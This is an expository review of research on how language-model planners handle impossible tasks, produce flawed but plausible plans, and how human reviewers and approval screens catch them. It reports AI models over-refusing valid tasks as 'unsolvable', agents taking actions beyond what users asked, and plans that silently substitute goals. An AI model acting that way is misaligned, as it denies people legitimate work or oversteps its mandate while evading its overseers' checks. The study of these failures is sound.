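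Reasoning cut the rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest one. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try when a short refusal would have been correct.

An agent that carries on with an impossible task doesn't necessarily fail silently, since it may discover halfway through that it can't take the payment and tell the user. Cheng and colleagues also list how many impossible tasks each model supposedly completed correctly, perhaps from memory of the public benchmarks. But these counts are identical to the number of tasks each model carried on with, 223 for GPT-5.5, so they can't show how many of those attempts ended badly.

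A Qwen3.5 model carried on with 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but with only 2.6% when it planned and a second model executed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required capabilities before the first tool call exposes the missing one. This rate should be read alongside results on possible tasks, since a system that answered STOP to everything would score 0%.

A task can also be impossible because the user left something out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, modified 100 solvable tasks in four ways and recorded how often each model refused:

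| What is wrong with the task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its constraints contradict each other | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| It lacks necessary information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool is gone | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| The necessary visual evidence is inaccessible | 89% | 16% | 53% |

A model can find a contradiction in the text of a task such as "Deliver the parcel and keep the truck at A all day". "Deliver the parcel" leaves out the destination, but nothing in its wording is wrong. A model can pick a town and write a fluent plan, and a user who wanted the parcel to go to C may not notice that the plan takes it to B. The older GPT-4o refused 78% of the contradictory tasks, nearly as many as GPT-5, but only 30% of the tasks with a missing tool.

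The lowest detection rates come from the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which deliberately used older models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of its impossible tasks was a delivery to a city that had lost its only truck. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks. Models that planned everything in advance gave 22 of the correct answers, 13 of them on one puzzle in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The models called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

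When the same models acted step by step, about nine in ten of the impossible tasks they failed to recognise ended with the simulator rejecting an action, so these failures were still loud.

The best evidence that learned planners can recognise impossible tasks comes from mazes. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) blocked a point that every route through a maze had to pass, then confirmed by exhaustive search that no route remained. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort identified 91% to 100% of the blocked mazes as impossible. They also solved 86% to 100% of the open ones, so they weren't calling every maze impossible. These results rule out the claim that language models always produce a plan.

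But success on mazes did not carry over to other problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of a set of competition mathematics problems and noticed only 21.2% of the contradictions that Peng and colleagues had planted in similar problems. Part of the difference may be that a maze shows all the relevant information, and a model only has to determine whether a route exists. In the tool tasks, a model has to work out that no combination of the remaining tools can complete the task.

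### The o1-preview test of 2024

OpenAI launched o1 with the claim that it could now identify unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the claim on 100 block-stacking tasks with three to five blocks. To make each task impossible, they added one condition to the goal, that a certain block must sit on a certain other block, which conflicted with the rest. They supplied the rules in PDDL so that the model couldn't reinterpret "on" to include a block further down the stack. They then repeated the test with random strings in place of the familiar names:

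| Response to an impossible task | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Says that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Returns an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Returns a full plan | 54% | 79% |

Valmeekam and colleagues count the empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan means the goal already holds. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats a goal that already holds as a separate type of faulty instruction. For the user, an empty plan is still a loud failure, or at least a puzzling one. The possible silent failures, in the bottom row, are a majority in both columns, although nobody measured how many of those plans would have fooled a reader.

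Earlier models generally did not call any of these tasks impossible, even those that were. o1-preview never called a solvable task impossible when the task used ordinary names, but it did so for 11.5% of solvable tasks with random names.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has since outscored the best symbolic planner in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, so o1-preview's results are mostly of historical interest. They show that as a model gained some ability to recognise impossible tasks, it also began to call some solvable tasks impossible.

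### Objects that are not in the room

In household robotics, a task is often impossible because something is missing. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models respond when an instruction doesn't match the scene. The researchers gave 12 models a task and a list of the objects in a simulated home. The models had to translate these into formal goals, which other components would turn into actions. The test set had 2,574 cases and four kinds of mismatch. The researchers mentioned an irrelevant object that wasn't there, removed an object that the task needed, replaced names with synonyms, or swapped in the contents of an unrelated scene.

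The models did worst on the last change. In the more demanding of two simulators, GPT-4o's goals included 60.9% of the missing objects, compared with 40.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One model, told to put a book on a shelf in a scene with a scanner, a table and a floor, wrote a goal with a numbered book on a numbered shelf. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with its thinking mode on, mentioning 61.9% of the missing objects, compared with 47.1% with it off. In the other simulator, where the instructions were closer to simple pick-and-place commands, the rates were much lower, and two models mentioned none of the missing objects.

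Chakraborty and colleagues also told each model which objects it had invented and asked it to revise. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the rate in the unrelated scenes from 66.5% to 25.4%, but many goals were still impossible for any robot in that home.

Some of these errors would cause loud failures at the next stage. A symbolic planner rejects a goal about an undeclared book as invalid input, just as it rejects an undeclared town. The same applies if a model uses a synonym, such as "bucket" for an object that the scene lists as "pail". A person would understand the synonym, but a program searching for "bucket" would find no matching object.

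Substitutions are harder to catch because they use real objects. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another correctly identified that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of picking up some clothes instead. A planner would accept either goal and return a valid plan, which the robot would then carry out.

### The price of saying "impossible"

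Training can make a model say "impossible" more often, but the model also has to say it about the right tasks. The possible outcomes fit into a two-by-two table, shown here with o1-preview's results on the tasks with random names:

| | The planner returns a plan | The planner says "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| **A plan exists** | Correct if the plan is valid (at most 88.5% of these tasks) | A false claim of impossibility, which is loud but may make the user give up (11.5%) |
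| **No plan exists** | A flawed plan, silent if it looks sound (79%) | Correct (16%) |

The remaining 5% of impossible tasks received an empty plan. Pushing the model to answer "impossible" more often moves answers from the left column to the right in both rows, which removes silent failures in the bottom row but adds false claims of impossibility in the top one. With 600 solvable and 100 impossible tasks, the rates in the table give 69 false claims and 16 correct ones, so a user who believed these claims would be wrong about four times out of five.

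Peng and colleagues worked out how a reward scheme can push a model too far in either direction. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and a correct "unsolvable" also earns 1. A false "unsolvable" earns *ρ*, which is zero or a penalty. Let *p* be the probability that the task is impossible, and *ε* the model's chance of solving it if it isn't. The expected rewards are:

- for attempting a solution, (1 − *p*)*ε*
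- for answering "unsolvable", *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

Attempting a plan has a higher expected reward than answering "unsolvable" only when *p* < (*ε* − *ρ*) / (1 + *ε* − *ρ*). For a weak model with *ε* = 0.1 and no penalty for wrongly answering "unsolvable", the limit is about 0.09. When the chance that a task is impossible exceeds about 9%, this model gets more reward by answering "unsolvable", and training can lead it to give that answer for every task. A half-point penalty raises the limit to 0.375. A strong model with *ε* = 0.9 has a limit of about 0.47 even without a penalty, so training is much less likely to make it refuse every task.

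The opposite collapse happens when the training set contains no impossible tasks. Answering "unsolvable" can then only lower the model's score, so the model learns to stop giving that answer. When Peng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on solvable problems alone, it detected 68.8% of unsolvable test problems without the penalty and 4.2% with it.

When the training set included both kinds of problem, the larger Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. A model that gets better at telling the two kinds apart can therefore avoid some of the trade-off. Part of the trade-off remained in a comparison of two shorter training runs, where adding the penalty raised accuracy on solvable problems from 60.6% to 62.6% but lowered detection from 84.8% to 81.5%. The ability to detect unsolvable problems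 transferred unevenly to new puzzles. On sliding-tile puzzles, which weren't in the training set, the trained model detected 15.8% of the unsolvable cases, up from none.

A high detection rate can be meaningless by itself, because a program that always printed "unsolvable" would identify every blocked maze and solve none of the open ones. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B identified 85.6% of the easier blocked mazes and also solved none of the open ones. Similarly, *VLN-NF* reports that simply adding a "not found" action to a robot navigation agent can make it give up too early.

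The best balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a wasted trip costs the haulage firm £400 and a wrongly cancelled delivery costs £100, the planner should return "impossible" when the chance that no plan exists exceeds 20%. Applying this threshold requires a planner that estimates that chance reliably.

### Confidence and agreement

A user could in principle leave the planner unchanged and look for signs that a problem is beyond it. Peng and colleagues counted how often models' responses stated that a problem was beyond their abilities, about the crudest form of stated confidence. These statements were a poor guide to failure. On Hitori, a logic puzzle about shading numbered squares, GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort was right 9% of the time and gave such a statement 1% of the time. The other 90% of its answers were wrong and included no such statement. Gemini 3 Pro got 58.1% of the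 mathematics problems right, with solvable and unsolvable problems weighted equally, and never stated that a problem was beyond its abilities.

Training can tie admissions of failure more closely to difficulty. Peng and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and calculated the share *β* that were correct. An admission earned a reward proportional to *τ* − *β*, where *τ* is a target accuracy that rose during training, so admitting failure raised the reward on problems the model usually got wrong and lowered it on those it usually got right. In the final version of Qwen3-4B, wrong answers without an admission made up about 15% of the total, down from 53%. Most of that improvement came from better answers, since the rate of admissions rose only from 5.9% to 6.9%.

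These figures don't measure numerical confidence, such as "90% sure", or agreement between repeated answers. There is reason to be cautious about agreement, because a language model samples repeated answers from the same probabilities, so they share the same biases. If 70% of the probability goes to plans that use the missing road to C, then on average seven out of ten answers will use that road. Answers can also disagree without being flawed, because a task can have several valid plans. In training, Peng and colleagues could compare the sampled answers with known solutions, but a dispatcher with ten matching plans can only check them against the map.

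## Flawed plans for solvable tasks

Language models also make mistakes on solvable tasks. Their plans may include a step that the rules forbid, or end before reaching the goal. The error rate depends on the model, the size of the task and how the user describes it. It has fallen quickly with newer models.

### How often the plans are wrong

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks for their comparison, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks included running a lift, pushing boxes in Sokoban, delivering packages by truck and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Because the tasks were new, the models had probably not seen them in training. Each model got one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist with reminders that every action must be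 applicable and that the plan must end in a goal state. VAL, a standard validator, then checked the plans.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini beat the best symbolic planner, which solved 234, but still failed on 115 tasks, or 32%. Many of these tasks are far larger than anything a person would plan by hand, so the failure rate on everyday tasks could be much lower.

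In the researchers' 2025 tests, with the symbolic planner LAMA as the baseline, replacing the names with random strings had the following effect:

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Familiar words evidently help the language models somewhat, but the models can solve many tasks without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro even solved more block-stacking tasks with random names (28) than with ordinary ones (21). Some of that difference may be luck, since the model had only one attempt per task. It also wrote much more intermediate reasoning when the names were random, which may have helped it avoid mistakes.

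*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tests newer models and now includes some run between June and September 2026. Eight models each attempted five sets of 100 tasks with four kinds of prompt, for a total of 16,000 runs. The tasks are small, with shortest solutions averaging about nine steps.

When the prompt contained PDDL, the strongest models made few mistakes. GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of the harder block-stacking tasks. In the Satellite domain, where the planner has to aim and calibrate satellites to take pictures, they solved 100% and 99% of the tasks, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks and 81% of the Satellite tasks. When the Satellite tasks were written in plain English without a worked example, GPT 6 Sol solved 10% and the other two solved none. These figures exclude runs that produced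 no usable plan.

Some of the worst results probably come from a fault in the test. On the harder block-stacking tasks, with a prompt in plain English and one worked example, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 0%. Their plans also had identical averages on the other measures, including 12.85 corrections needed to make a plan valid. Three different models are unlikely to fail so uniformly, so the prompt or parser was probably faulty. The PDDL results are a better guide to what the models can do.

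### Can language models plan?

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the o1-preview tests, and colleagues published a position paper with a title that begins "LLMs can't plan". *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) summarises the group's view that language models are approximate sources of knowledge and that an external verifier has to check what they propose. The group had found that the models of the time often failed on simple tasks that symbolic planners solve easily.

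"Can't plan" no longer describes what models achieve. A model can plan, by any practical standard, if it solves more competition tasks than the best symbolic planner. The group's other claim, that nothing guarantees the next plan will be valid, still holds, and Corrêa and colleagues agree with it. They do not claim that the models can replace planners, and they note how much more hardware the models need. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory. Both sides recommend checking every plan with a validator.

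Researchers still disagree about how the models succeed. If a model mainly adapts solutions it has seen, it should do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained models on planning tasks and found that they did poorly when a test differed from the training data, for example by requiring longer plans. But GPT-5 solved 152 new tasks full of random strings, which is hard to explain by recall. The question also matters to people who only want a working plan, because a model that relies on familiar patterns can fail on an unusual task and still write its answer in the usual style.

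### Equal scores, different failures

LAMA solved 204 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. LAMA is sound, so it returned no plan for the 156 tasks it did not solve, and the user knew that it had failed. GPT-5 returned an answer to every task within 30 minutes. As many as 155 of those answers could have been flawed plans, and a user without a validator could not have told them from the 205 valid ones.

Corrêa and colleagues count a task as solved if the output contains a valid plan, but they do not divide the unsolved tasks into those with an invalid plan and those with no plan. The number of flawed plans is therefore unknown, including among the 115 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve. The study's failure counts give only an upper limit on how often the best models fail silently.

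An earlier study, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), shows that models with the same score can fail in very different ways. It tested nine language models and Fast Downward on 93 competition tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode and o1 both solved 59. In Tidybot, a domain in which a robot tidies a house, each solved 1 task out of 19. Claude's Tidybot plans had 36.1 steps on average, of which the robot could carry out the first 4.3. The average for o1 was 4.5 steps, because it often concluded that no solution existed and returned no plan. That conclusion was usually wrong, since Fast Downward solved 17 of the 19 tasks. But a user of o1 would mostly have known that there was nothing to carry out, while a user of Claude would have had a long plan that failed after a few steps.

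The newer models differ in another way. Armony and colleagues report the same success rate for three of them in the Satellite domain, averaged over the four kinds of prompt. The flawed plans break down very differently:

| Model | Valid plan | Every step allowed, goal missed | At least one forbidden step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT 6 Sol | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 15% | 46% |

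If the satellites' control software refused any command whose preconditions didn't hold, it would stop 46% of Gemini's plans, and an operator would see the error. It would stop only 3% of GPT 6 Sol's plans, and another 58% would run to the end without an error message but leave some of the work undone. The 39% figures are identical partly because they are averages; the three models' results from PDDL alone were 81%, 100% and 99%.

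Of the 16,000 runs in the same study, 5,479 produced no usable plan because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the parser couldn't read. The published percentages imply that about 3,500 of the remaining plans were valid and about 7,000 were flawed, so flawed plans were more common than missing ones. These totals combine frontier models with small ones and include the suspicious prompts, so the ratio of flawed to missing plans may not hold for any particular model.

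### Four kinds of flaw

The delivery from A to C can illustrate the main ways in which a plan goes wrong:

| Flaw | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | Load, drive to C, unload | No road joins A and C |
| Goal not reached | Load, drive to B, drive to C | The parcel is still in the truck |
| Invented object | Load, drive to B, move the parcel to the van, drive the van to C, unload | The task has no van |
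| Broken constraint | Load, drive to B, unload, load, drive to C, unload | The user asked that the parcel stay in the truck until C |

The last plan obeys the domain model and delivers the parcel. It fails only because it violates a request that the model doesn't contain, so a validator would accept it. Everyday planning often involves such requests. Armony and colleagues note that TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which language models draw up travel plans, reports the share of constraints that the plans satisfy. A high share can be misleading, because an itinerary that meets nine requests out of ten is still useless if the tenth is a budget that the traveller can't exceed.

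Kumar and Cohen measured forbidden steps and missed goals separately. They gave the language model DeepSeek V3 a map of two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid and asked for a route from one room to the other. With a plain prompt, only 16% of the routes stayed on the grid and avoided the walls, and none of them reached the goal. Of the established techniques they tried, sampling five answers and taking a majority vote worked best. It raised the share of permitted routes to 59% and the share that also reached the goal to 45%. Even then, 41% of routes went through a wall or off the grid, although the map was in the prompt.

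Kumar and Cohen's method adds short corrections to the prompt. In each practice task, a program finds the model's first forbidden step and adds an example with the correct answer at that point, such as a list of the possible moves from that square. After 60 practice tasks, 89% of the routes obeyed the rules, and all of those reached the goal. Using 20,000 characters of complete solved examples instead, about ten times as much text, gave a success rate of 9%. Kumar and Cohen suspect that the model often fails to use the rules in its prompt, and that a complete solution doesn't help because it doesn't include the reason each step is allowed.

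Other techniques remove forbidden steps without getting many more plans to the goal. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before or between the steps of its answer. Huang and colleagues trained models to do this and found that more of their plans became executable (containing only permitted steps), but no more became valid (also reaching the goal). They regard this as progress that a success rate alone doesn't show. Armony and colleagues found a similar pattern in Satellite. When the prompt asked the models to keep track of the state after each action, 96% of the plans were executable but only 17% were valid, compared with 65% and 57% for plans generated from PDDL.

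This kind of progress makes errors harder to find. A reader who checks "load, drive to C, unload" one step at a time will find the missing road, but will find nothing wrong with "load, drive to B, drive to C", because the error is the omission of "unload". To notice that, the reader has to work out where the parcel ends up and compare it with the goal.

Some plans may miss the goal only because they were cut off by the model's output limit or by the parser. This probably happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easiest block-stacking tasks, when it was given one worked example in plain English. Every step it wrote was permitted and matched a correct plan, but only 34% of the plans were valid, and the average plan needed 2.7 corrections. The same model solved all of the harder block-stacking tasks when they were given in PDDL, so it is unlikely to have found the easy ones too difficult. The cause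 makes no difference to the recipient if the plan stops after a sensible step.

### Where plans break

Researchers usually look only for the first forbidden step. Kumar and Cohen explain that a forbidden step leaves the next state undefined, so later errors may just be consequences of it. If a plan has the truck drive from A to C with no road between them, the domain model doesn't define where the truck is afterwards or whether it can unload at C.

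Goebel and Zips counted how many steps of each plan a robot could carry out before that point. Their hardest domains included Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks. The robot can hold only one object at a time, and it can fill a glass only if the glass is clean and empty.

| Planner | Average steps in plan | Average steps executed | Barman tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 98.7 | 98.7 | 14 of 14 |
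| o1 | 78.8 | 44.6 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking mode | 99.9 | 20.9 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96.9 | 10.6 | 0 of 14 |

Without its thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote plans nearly the same length as Fast Downward's, but the robot had to stop about a tenth of the way through. In the easier Elevator domain, seven of the nine models solved every task. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models are likely to do better.

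Flawed plans from newer models also tend to break early. According to Armony and colleagues, 58.3% of all invalid plans fail at the first action. The suspicious prompts probably inflate this figure, since nearly all the plans they produced failed immediately. But the pattern also appears in PDDL results. In the Elevator domain, 65% of Claude Opus 4.8's plans were valid, and the average plan was executable for the first 69% of its length. Valid plans count as 100% in that average, so the invalid ones must have been executable for only about a tenth of their length on average.

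An early break in a plan helps if a machine executes the plan and checks preconditions, because the failure becomes loud before much has happened. A truck whose first instruction is impossible, for instance, never leaves the depot. An early break helps less if the user relies on the plan as a whole, for example to quote a delivery date to a customer.

Armony and colleagues also tested how close the invalid plans were to working. They used a correct plan to guide simple repairs, such as moving steps from the start to the end, exchanging object names throughout and removing steps that didn't fit. On tasks with a two-step solution, the repairs raised the number of valid plans by 27.6% for 2025 models and 11.1% for newer ones. On tasks with a six-step solution, the increases were 13.5% and zero. The 2025 models had often written a good plan for a slightly different task, such as one with two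 blocks exchanged. The newer models make fewer of these near misses, so their remaining flaws are harder to repair by rearranging the text.

### The arithmetic of length

A common argument holds that long plans from language models must fail because small errors add up. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and an error in one step doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, a plan of *n* steps is entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ:

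| Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues use the figure for 100 steps to explain why a model that chooses each word by probability can't guarantee that a long plan is correct. The calculation shows that a model that is almost always right on a single step can still get most of its long plans wrong. It also shows that when errors are rare, a modest improvement in accuracy lets a model manage much longer plans.

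The calculation is a poor forecast for particular models, though. Corrêa and colleagues report that language models produced several valid plans with more than 500 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete a 500-step plan about once in 150 attempts. A 50% chance of success would require about 99.86% accuracy, or one error in 720 steps. Either these models are very accurate at each step, or the formula's assumptions about errors don't hold.

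The formula's assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because long plans often repeat a short pattern. A lift that carries one passenger at a time goes to the passenger's floor, lets the passenger in, goes to the destination and lets the passenger out. A model that understands this pattern can repeat it for hundreds of passengers, while one that misunderstands it will get every passenger wrong. Under the formula, the first error would be about equally likely to fall anywhere in a flawed plan, so on average it would come a little before the middle. In Claude Opus 4.8's invalid Elevator plans, the first error came about a tenth of the way in. This suggests that the model misread some tasks from the start and handled others correctly throughout, although a parser that garbled the first line of some plans would produce the same figures.

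Reasoning models also depart from the formula when they correct an error in their intermediate text, and a detour adds steps without making a plan invalid. Length makes planning harder, but length alone doesn't determine how likely a plan is to be wrong.

### Why a flawed plan can look sound

Only the first step of "load, drive to C, unload" can be executed, so a program would score the plan as one-third executable. Yet the distant dispatcher saw nothing wrong with it. How far a plan can be executed is therefore a poor guide to how convincing it looks.

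Researchers have measured some of the features that might make a plan convincing, including format and length. About two-thirds of the runs by Armony and colleagues produced text that a simple program could read as a list of actions, but most of those plans were invalid. Claude Sonnet 3.7's Barman plans were within two steps of Fast Downward's on average, so a reader who knew roughly how long such plans should be would have found nothing suspicious in their length.

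Armony and colleagues also measured how closely each plan resembled a correct reference plan. An action scores 1 if the reference plan has the same action in the same position, 0.5 if the action appears elsewhere in that plan, and less if only part of it matches. GPT 6 Sol's Satellite plans from PDDL were all valid but averaged only 0.32, because many different plans can solve the same task. Its plans from plain English without an example averaged higher, at 0.48, although only 10% of them were valid. The score averages only the actions present, so it does not penalize a plan for missing its last steps.

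How people ask for a plan can make it more persuasive. Goebel and Zips required the models to give a reason for every action and confirm that it was correct. These explanations could help a careful reader find the error, but in a 97-step plan that fails after about 11 steps, most of the confirmations are for steps the robot will never reach.

A flawed plan with only one bad step can also pass a quick check. Someone who examines five randomly chosen steps of a fifty-step plan has a one-in-ten chance of including the bad one, and must then recognise that it is wrong. A plan that fails to reach the goal because it omits a step has no bad step to find.

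The claim that readers accept such plans is an inference from these features. Armony and colleagues write that models generate "superficially plausible actions" when they fail to reason about a task, but the team measured plausibility with formulas and did not ask anyone to judge the plans. Corrêa and colleagues and Goebel and Zips also used programs to check the results. Their counts show that flawed plans are common in some settings and can resemble good ones in format, length and choice of actions. Finding out how many of them a person would accept requires experiments with human reviewers.

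## What human reviewers catch

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which airline pilots reviewed routes proposed by a computer. The researchers gave 30 pilots four simulated flights that ran into bad weather and asked what the aircraft should do. The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Their flight-planning program could search for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. But, as in the low bridge example, the fault was in the model. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so the program could recommend a route close to a storm without any warning.

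### A gap between two storms

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's default suggestion passed between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have grown together. A route further west was a better choice. Each pilot used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version:

| What the program did | Pilots who chose the poor route | Pilots who worked out more than one kind of route |
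|---|---|---|
| Calculated fuel and times for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Also suggested routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also suggested a route automatically | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots against one, for which Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.30. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time.

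Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out an alternative in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast included moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then returned to the computer's suggestion without asking whether the storms might move. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, since these pilots checked the plan but did not consider its one flaw.

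The first flight gives stronger evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots think about. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took the computer's route. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose the same one, and six kept further away from the storm. This difference is statistically significant. To draw a route, pilots had to zoom in where it came close to the bad weather, and several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. The pilots with a ready-made route mostly looked at it on the national map and saw no problem. All these routes were reasonable, so on this flight the extra caution made little difference.

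Pilots who drew routes by hand also made poor choices. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own went south around a storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 took the northern route. On the third flight, the one pilot who drew the poor route himself had picked each waypoint separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another pilot flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

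### Symbolic plans and language-model plans

Few studies have asked people to judge plans from both symbolic and learned planners. For *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues recruited 30 people online and showed them plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from the symbolic planner Fast Downward and two from the language model GPT-4o, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

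On average, participants judged 1.76 of the two symbolic plans correctly and 1.52 of the two language-model plans. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.071). Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because every symbolic plan was correct and half of the language model's plans were wrong. Someone who accepted every plan unread would have scored 2 on the symbolic plans and 1 on the language model's. Participants did worse than that on the symbolic plans and better on the language model's.

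A reviewer's miss rate is the share of flawed plans they accept, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound plans they reject. For the symbolic plans, all errors were false alarms, at a rate of 12%. Chen and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error for the language model's plans, but their results allow a rough estimate of the miss rate. Each participant saw one sound plan and one flawed one, and made 0.48 errors on average. If the false alarm rate was again 12%, the sound plan accounts for 0.12 of those errors and the flawed plan for the other 0.36, which gives a miss rate of about 36%.

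In another part of the study, participants received an explanation with each of the language model's plans, and their score rose from 1.52 to 1.76 (*p* = 0.020). But the explanations began with the answer, and participants saw them before deciding. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball. The result shows that people do better when someone tells them whether a plan is right, though even then they made errors on 12% of the plans. It isn't evidence that a planner's own reasons, which may be mistaken, would help them.

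When participants could also ask the language model to rewrite a plan from a chosen step onwards, they scored 1.38, lower than without this option, and trusted the planner slightly more. Neither difference is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that revising a plan had corrected it.

### Plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people struggle to tell flawed plans from sound ones. In the study, 248 people supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans contained flaws. Before each plan was carried out, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

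The following results are for the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor its execution:

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 out of 5 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 out of 5 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 out of 5 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 out of 5 | 94% | 95% |
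| Book flights | 5 out of 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 out of 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost useless for judging a plan's quality.

Some of the flaws would have been hard for anyone to see. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. The plan would look complete to anyone who didn't know that rule. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so the people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request, and nobody could have caught that error by reviewing only the plan.

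He and colleagues let other participants edit the plans, expecting better plans and better-placed trust. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 because some people split the overloaded step in two. But people also damaged correct plans, and the alarm plan's rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group. Taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding and left participants less confident in the plans, but their trust was no better placed. One participant reported mostly leaving the default plans unchanged because "they looked fine."

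He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were plausible, with clear numbered steps that covered most of the request. This is a reasonable explanation, but the study did not compare plausible plans with implausible ones.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many current systems ask the user to approve individual actions as an agent works. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching actions. These were mistakes about what the user wanted, so no check against a list of permitted actions would have caught them.

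Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, examined how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and the recipient both look right, and the request is wrong only because of an earlier step. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

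| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
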